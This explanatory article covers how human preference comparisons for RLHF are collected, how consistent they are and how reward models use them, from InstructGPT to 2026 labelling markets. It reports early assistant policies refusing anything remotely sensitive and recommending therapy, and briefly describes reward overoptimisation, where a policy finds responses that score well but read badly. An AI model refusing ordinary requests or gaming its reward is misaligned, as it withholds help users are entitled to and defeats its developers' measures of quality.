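# Human rankings of model responses: how they are collected, how consistent they are, and how reward models are refreshed on new outputs

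## Why people compare responses, and what the comparisons are for

A large language model first learns from a huge body of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. That skill alone does not make it a useful assistant. It may answer a question with a list of further questions, for example, because such lists are common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this training requires a measure of how good a response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases that measure on people's choices. Paid labellers read several of the model's responses to one prompt (the text a user types in) and pick the best or rank them all. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the labellers' choices and gives any response a single score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

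### The three steps of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the process that most later accounts start from. GPT-3, a language model, could continue almost any text but often failed to do what a user asked. The team, at OpenAI, turned it into a family of models called InstructGPT.

First, the team gathered about 13,000 prompts, some from labellers and some from customers who had tried earlier OpenAI models. Labellers wrote answers to these prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, producing the supervised model.

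Next, the labellers ranked responses instead of writing them. They did this for about 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine responses at a time, most of them from supervised models. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, each a judgement that one response is better than another, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. To build the reward model, the team took a supervised model, removed the final layer, which produces the next word, and had the model output a single number instead. In each comparison, training raises that number for the response the labeller ranked higher and lowers it for the other.

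The last step needs no labellers. It starts with a copy of the supervised model, here called the policy, meaning a model that produces a response to a prompt. The policy answers a prompt from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A team can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

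There is a catch in the last step. The reward model is only an imitation of the labellers, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score; π is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀ the probability that the supervised model writes it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that training has made ten times more likely loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have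 moved from the supervised model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for using it. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

The method became well known because of its results. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This matters because a model trained on certain people's choices would be expected to please those people. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned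 that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

### Why not a formula, more examples or a mark out of ten

Researchers ask people to compare responses because nobody can write down exactly what makes a response good. Summaries can be scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. But a summary can share many words with the reference and get the story wrong, and a good summary in different words scores badly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised some summaries for ROUGE and others for a reward model, people judged the reward-model summaries better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the same problem for a robot that must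 clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. A helpful answer is no easier to define. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

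A developer could also stop after the first step and pay for more written answers. Stiennon and colleagues argued that imitation training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so an invented fact counts no more than an unexpected synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Some tasks are also too hard for people to demonstrate. For example, people can tell which of two attempts at a backflip came closer even if they couldn't steer a simulated robot through one, joint by joint.

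People can compare responses or give each one an absolute score. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same experience with text. People struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. This is plausible, since people may use a scoring scale differently, but they don't need a shared scale to choose between two texts. However, both teams were describing what they had noticed while running their experiments, and a more direct test had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues removed human inconsistency by replacing the human with a program that had access to the true score, then trained one reward model on comparisons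 and another on the scores. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely there. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

Comparisons also lose information. A choice alone does not record how much better the preferred response was, and a labeller shown two false answers may still have to choose one.

Reward models are used because people judge responses too slowly to score every one produced in training. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained each policy on two million responses. For their two simplest tasks, which were about writing style, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a reward model that could score those responses. Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a reward model reduced the human feedback needed in their experiments by roughly a factor of a thousand.

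### From choices to scores

A labeller gives a choice and the reward model gives a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

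P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. With a gap of 1, the chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further point adds less certainty than the one before. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

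Only the gaps between scores matter, so a score means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every response's score would change no prediction, and Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the answers their labellers had written. The formula also makes the strong assumption that gaps add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it requires that they choose A over C 88% of the time, whether or not real people do. It also cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes, so it treats an even split between them as if the two responses were equally good.

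Christiano and colleagues thought the formula for predicting choices from scores needed one change, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models' predictions against people's actual choices. The predictions matched very closely for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models also trained on harmfulness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than the score gaps implied.

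### From simulated robots to assistants

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later, asking labellers to choose the best of four texts. It worked well for style, and people preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's about 86% of the time. It worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human judgements the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tried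 again with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. People now preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022 two teams extended the method from summaries to general assistants, Ouyang and colleagues with InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues with a model that labellers chatted with, choosing between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues skipped the step of training on written answers, and for part of the project they retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week.

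### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons were the main source of reward in the systems of 2022, but developers now use other sources too. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum that has a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests, the check can serve as the reward and no one needs to compare responses. Most of what people want from an assistant cannot be checked this way. For these tasks, developers can supplement human comparisons with AI judges, language models that compare or grade responses in a labeller's place.

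An AI judge often works from a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines this as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone. Rubrics spell out what a labeller only senses when comparing responses, but several methods from 2026 still get their rubrics from comparisons. In that paper's method, one model writes the rubric, another uses it to judge two responses, and both are trained so that the verdicts match recorded preferences. *C2* (2026) adds a step in which the judge first decides whether the rubric is helpful or misleading, and judges without it if it is misleading.

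The clearest case for human data is in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which studies long research reports written by AI. Rubrics tailored to each question predicted people's choices between reports better than general rubrics that people had written in advance. Most of the gain came from training on human preferences, and an AI-generated quality score contributed less. Accuracy was still modest. With the preference reward alone, the method picked the report people preferred in just under 65% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

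Large laboratories publish little about what they do, so their practices are harder to establish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes human-preference data in its description of the model's later training. It also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures; a critic here is presumably a model that grades responses. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, describes the training data in almost identical words. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the repeated wording is weak evidence about the newer models. Neither document gives the number of comparisons. Google's business customers can also tune a Gemini model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses that they supply. Google Cloud's *About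 preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels or example answers alone.

Anthropic also still pays people to compare responses. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' tasks, before safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But the stated aim of the later training is now an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Four years earlier, Bai and colleagues had mostly let their labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

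## What labellers see and what they are asked to do

A developer decides which prompts to use, which models will answer them, how many answers to show and what labellers may say about them before any responses are compared. Projects differ widely in these choices, some of which have affected the finished models in ways their developers did not intend.

### Prompts and candidate responses

InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to prompts that mostly came from customers. Of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, customers typed 26,584 into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. Ouyang and colleagues needed the labellers' prompts to get started, because people rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. They asked labellers for three kinds: any task the labeller could think of, an instruction with several worked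 examples, and tasks based on what people had said they wanted when they joined the waiting list. Nearly half of the prompts in the final set asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and about 12% were open questions.

A labeller who judges responses to someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. InstructGPT's labellers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Anthropic's labellers wrote their own messages, so they knew what they wanted, but paid labellers may not ask for the same things as customers.

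Labellers can only choose among the responses they are shown, so it also matters which models wrote them. InstructGPT's responses came mostly from supervised models. Bai and colleagues began with a 52-billion-parameter model trained to respond as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. Later, this model wrote several replies, usually 16, and an early reward model picked which to show. Finally, they used models trained by reinforcement learning. Both replies could come from the same model. For Llama 3, Meta instead used two different models for each prompt. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), these could differ in their training data and methods, which made the responses more varied. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, drew on 17 models and also used two different ones for each prompt.

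Under the guidelines printed in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), labellers see responses marked only A and B, in a random order for each prompt, so that they cannot work out which version of the model wrote which. Without random ordering, it can be hard to tell whether labellers prefer a response for its quality or its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or labellers may have favoured whichever response they read last. The second responses also received higher helpfulness ratings more often, but labellers gave those ratings while looking at both responses, so position could have affected the ratings too.

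In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), labellers leaned the other way, choosing the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The same people had rated every response individually on a separate occasion, in a different order, and had given the first responses higher scores then too. The lean in that dataset therefore seems to reflect quality rather than position.

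### Two interfaces from 2022

InstructGPT labellers first looked at the responses one at a time. Each response appeared beside a scale for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and a list of yes/no questions. Labellers answered whether the response failed to follow the instruction, made something up, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Other questions covered sexual and violent content, harmful advice, insults to protected groups, and whether the response expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. Labellers then saw all the responses together and ranked them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged them to give the same rank to responses that were about equally good.

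The team trained the reward model only on the rankings. It used the scores and yes/no answers to compare finished models on particular faults, such as how often each one invented facts. Labellers were originally also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team replaced that question with the narrower ones about content because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

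In Anthropic's chat interface, the labeller picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn and marked how strong the preference was. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the labeller wrote the next message. A labeller who kept picking the better reply therefore also improved the conversation in which later comparisons were made. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight.

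Some newer interfaces collect more detail and make more use of it. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle sensitive information, labellers chose between two responses, marked whether each leaked something private or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice in writing. In one version of the method, a model reads all of these notes when it scores new responses to the same prompt, so the notes contribute directly to training.

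In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts judged AI-written answers to searches on the social media platform RedNote, giving detailed scores as well as an overall ranking of pairs. One group saw only the query and the answer, as a user would. The other also saw an AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited, which helped them spot plausible-sounding errors but could also lead them to trust the judge too much. Senior experts decided when the two groups disagreed. The team used the results to calibrate its AI judges, which then supplied much of the reward.

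### Ties and degrees of preference

A labeller who sees little difference between two responses may be allowed to call it a tie or mark a weak preference, or may be required to choose one. For Llama 3, Meta's labellers rated their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other, and Meta trained the reward model only on comparisons with one of the top two ratings. The scale for Llama 2, a year earlier, was almost the same, but its lowest rating was "negligibly better/unsure".

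Some evidence suggests that weak preferences are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses that made different use of an assistant's memory, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them repeated some of their comparisons three days later. When they had first called a response much better, they favoured it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 repeated comparisons, the size of the gap is uncertain. Discarding weak preferences would also remove the close comparisons from which a reward model might learn finer distinctions.

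Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted labellers to look harder at small differences. Each labeller had to pick a response and call it slightly better, better or much better, unless they said that neither response was valid. Ties still appeared when the team combined the answers. Three to five labellers judged each pair, and the team averaged the three answers closest to each other. In 22% of pairs the average rounded to zero because the labellers had disagreed about which response was better, and the team left these pairs out of training.

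For some prompts, Llama 3's data also includes a third response, an edited version of the chosen one, which ranks above both originals. The edit turns one comparison into three and can give the reward model an example that is better than either model's output.

### How much a ranking is worth

A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36, but some of these comparisons follow from others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so comparing A with C adds no information.

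A ranking of several responses can carry less information than independent choices between every pair of them. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, so independent choices between the six pairs in a set of four responses could carry six bits. Four responses can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Nine responses can go in 362,880 orders, which gives at most 18.5 bits, about half of what independent choices between their 36 pairs could carry. Allowing ties raises these limits, to 6.2 bits for four responses, but it also gives each independent choice a third possible answer, so the ranking can still carry less.

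Comparisons from one ranking also share errors, because a labeller who misreads one of nine responses can get all eight comparisons involving it wrong. So 36 comparisons from one ranking provide much less information than 36 from different prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues had to allow for the overlap in training.

Ranking is still efficient, because labellers spend much of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked raised the average to only 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite counted as better than the original without anyone having to confirm that it was. This produced an average of 10.4 comparisons per pair of answers instead of one.

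Best–worst scaling is a compromise between choosing and ranking. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which measures how heavily models flatter their users, labellers saw four sentences of praise and picked the most intense and the least intense. Two picks settle five of the six comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two open. The formats compare as follows, assuming no ties and no mistakes:

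| Format | Items read | Comparisons | Maximum bits | Bits per item read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

The real advantage of long rankings is probably smaller, since nine responses are harder to keep in mind than two. Degrees of preference also narrow the gap. Llama 3's scale has four steps in each direction, so a single pair has eight possible answers and can carry up to three bits. A team that shows two responses at a time can also cover more prompts for the same amount of reading. Meta gave this greater variety of prompts as its main reason for using pairs in Llama 2.

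### Do ratings and choices agree?

The early teams preferred comparisons to scores largely because of their experience with labellers. Later researchers have collected both for the same material, and the two often conflict.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses to general instructions from 1 to 7, and separately asked people to choose the better of two responses or call them equal. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in about 60% of 500 pairs. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other did not. In another 14%, the response with the higher rating lost the direct comparison. These reversals make up about a third of the pairs for which both formats picked a winner.

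Switching between ratings and choices made about as much difference as switching labellers. Bansal and colleagues found that one labeller's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices match about 63% of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar in 2025, with a tighter design in which each labeller used both formats on the same pairs. The labellers were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, and they judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's chat data. A student's ratings matched their own direct choices 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with anything. Direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time, or 81% with ties counted as compatible. Choices were not clearly more consistent than ratings, since two students' ratings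 matched less often under the strict count (54%) but more often when ties counted as compatible (86%). The pairs that students disagreed on most in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed on most in the other.

Comparisons have done better in some other domains. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by choosing between pairs and by rating each painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.795 for rankings built from pairwise choices and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many choices as ratings, but choices still produced more agreement when the team equalised the numbers. Ratings, however, tied the results to a scale with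 a fixed meaning. Choices alone could not show how a landscape compared with a figure painting, because the experts only compared paintings of the same type.

The gain was much smaller for machine translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark the errors in single translations, mark the errors in two translations side by side, or choose the better of two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement for Chinese to English was 0.218 when translators marked errors in single translations and 0.238 when they chose the better of two. For English to German, the figures were 0.235 and 0.240. Agreement was higher when they marked errors side by side, at 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. The main advantage of choosing the better translation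 was that it cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

For training, the most important difference between the formats is how good a reward model each produces. Wang and colleagues could test this directly because they had ratings and choices for the same general-purpose prompts and responses. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better response, and one trained on plain choices scored 91.5%. Training first on the ratings and then on the choices, with more weight on strong preferences, gave 93.7%. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, a difference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

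The format can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against another model's answers. When people chose between answers, the reward model trained on choices improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A team that tests its model with the same format it trained on may therefore overestimate its progress.

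*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparing responses directly can lead AI judges to exaggerate small differences in tone or style. People may not behave in the same way.

### How the question shapes the data

Two teams can use the same labelling interface and get different data if they give labellers different instructions. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked responses for training. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from rankings based on a different standard from the one people later used to judge the policy.

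Bai and colleagues ran into a more serious problem with their harmlessness data, which they collected by red teaming. In red teaming, labellers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery. The interface was nearly the same as the one for helpfulness, but labellers had to choose the more harmful of the two replies. This let them keep exploiting a weakness once they found it, which suited the team's other research on harmful behaviour. For training, the team treated the other reply as the preferred one.

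Reversing the choice in this way produces different data from asking for the better reply. The more harmful reply stayed in the conversation, so every later comparison took place in an exchange that had already turned harmful. The reward model's training data therefore included many examples of bad and less bad replies, but no excellent replies to harmful requests after the first turn.

A curt refusal was therefore enough to earn a high score. Refusing is also easy to learn, since the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful and say that it cannot answer. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these policies too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They had hoped for what they called a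 "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, but more red-teaming data of the same kind would not have produced one.

The team reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have labellers choose the best reply in future. But in early trials, some labellers found it confusing to provoke a harmful reply and then pick the least harmful one, and they often chose the wrong reply by mistake.

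## Who the labellers are, and how they are selected, instructed and checked

Guidelines leave many decisions to the labeller, so the data also depends on who the labellers are. For the general assistant it built in 2022, OpenAI tested candidates first and hired people who mostly agreed with its researchers. For its own assistant that year, Anthropic let a large number of people start work and kept those who wrote the best conversations.

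### Two workforces from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Some of InstructGPT's prompts touched on controversial subjects, and the team wanted people who would notice when a response might offend or harm someone. Candidates took a test in four parts:

1. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the team measured how often their flags matched the researchers' own.
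2. They ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and the team compared their rankings with the researchers'.
3. They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The fourth part was a substitute for choosing people by background, which the researchers could not do for legal reasons. They looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average mark of 6 on the third. These cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final selection by judgement, without knowing who the candidates were. They kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

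Bai and colleagues first recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays people per task for small online jobs. They invited only workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification, because spot checks of the wider pool had found much weaker work. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, so the team evaluated only them. It read their conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also good judges of replies. Further hires from Upwork brought this "select" group to about 30.

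The team had considered the usual method, in which researchers agree on the right answers, called gold labels, for a small set of items and mix those items into everyone's work. This was hard to arrange because every labeller was having a different conversation with a model that kept changing. The team also had labellers review one another's choices, but found that the better two replies were, the harder it was to choose between them. Labellers who often raised difficult subjects therefore tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting labellers by agreement would have penalised some of those the team most wanted to keep.

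The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that the two matched only about 63% of the time. Even so, a reward model trained on the workers' choices picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, on which people had averaged 75%. Neither team tried the other's hiring method on its own task, so the two projects do not show which method produces better data.

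### What guidelines settle, and what they leave open

Guidelines are most useful when two qualities conflict. The written instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, unlike those for its training data, put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Labellers were to favour the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

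Under the rule, labellers were to prefer a far more useful dinner menu even if it got the origin of a dish slightly wrong. If the user asked about the dose of a medicine, they were to prefer the more accurate response, even if it was much less useful. When two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or called a tie if they could not tell which that was. For borderline cases, they asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

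The rule makes choices more uniform, but labellers still have to decide what counts as "much" or "slightly". Defining the right choice more precisely makes the labels reflect more of the team's own preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 paper on long research reports, deliberately left more to the labellers. They considered four qualities with no fixed weights, because the team wanted to record how people trade them off for themselves. A priority order applied only when the qualities conflicted, with answering the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence.

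Guidelines can also give a model unwanted habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, but they did not test this by collecting data under a different instruction.

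Labellers do not always follow the guidelines. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but told them firmly that lying isn't helpful, that the model had no internet access, and that it often made up websites. Workers still often chose replies with broken links, which they could have checked with one click. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task and so earned more by finishing conversations quickly. Checking facts may therefore have reduced their earnings.

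Both teams also changed their guidance as they went. OpenAI's researchers rewrote instructions that labellers found confusing or inconsistent. Anthropic's researchers sent workers new ideas over Slack, such as testing whether the model would correct them if they asked why it is important to put machine screws in pasta. A reward model trained on all of a project's comparisons may therefore learn from several slightly different standards. Bai and colleagues also thought that their workers had probably improved during the project, which made it harder to tell how much of the later models' improvement came from weekly retraining.

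### Whose preferences the model learned

OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their labellers. At OpenAI, 19 of about 40 replied. Anthropic reported the results for its select workers separately from those for the larger group, which mostly did red teaming.

| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, select (28) | Anthropic, general (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
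| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The most common nationalities among InstructGPT's respondents were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. So few people replied that each one accounts for about five percentage points, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. Even so, the two companies clearly drew on different populations, and neither group resembled the public that would use the models.

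Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned their own preferences, among others, because they wrote the labelling instructions and ruled on difficult cases. The customers whose prompts they used also influenced what it learned. Most of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a response would mostly affect that group.

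To test whether its reward models had learned the preferences of particular labellers, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on, so most of what they had learned also applied to other people in the workforce. But all of these labellers had passed the same screening test. The separate group that also preferred InstructGPT had not taken the test, but it came from the same two suppliers, so its choices are weak evidence about anyone outside that labour market.

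### Experts and pay in 2026

Companies now recruit many labellers for their professional knowledge. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) reports that people in the industry had begun to worry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. AI companies responded by paying professionals to define good work in their own fields. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, before paying its contractors.

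AI companies usually recruit labellers through intermediaries. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including cooks, osteopaths, lawyers and doctors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews. Fortune (2026) found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's website gave an average of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. If these figures all describe the same period, the average person works five to six hours a week. OpenAI's team in 2022, by contrast, wanted a small group who did the work full-time.

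Pay for similar work varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares median advertised rates for jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Advertised rates may differ from what people earned, and jobs within one category may demand different levels of skill. In 2022, 17 of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Bai and colleagues tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, and raised the fee per task when a slower model made the work take longer.

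The work can be insecure even when the hourly pay is high. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project after agreeing to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria for it. Managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She was next offered work evaluating chatbot conversations, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining a training call on a Sunday evening. This is one person's experience, but a labeller who does not know what a model is for has less to go on when the guidelines are unclear, whereas InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers.

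### Practice pairs, hidden pairs and repeated labels

Projects also test expert labellers, because expertise does not guarantee careful work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* used 16 labellers, all of whom had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long reports critically in Chinese and English. Before starting, each labeller judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had already agreed on the answers. Labellers had to match at least 80% of these answers and discuss their results with the lead labeller.

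A test of this length keeps out nearly everyone who guesses. If the pairs are equally difficult, someone choosing at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing. The test is much less precise at judging people who try. A labeller who would match the researchers on 70% of all such pairs passes 24% of the time, and one who would match them on 80% fails 37% of the time. The test also can't show how carefully someone will work weeks later.

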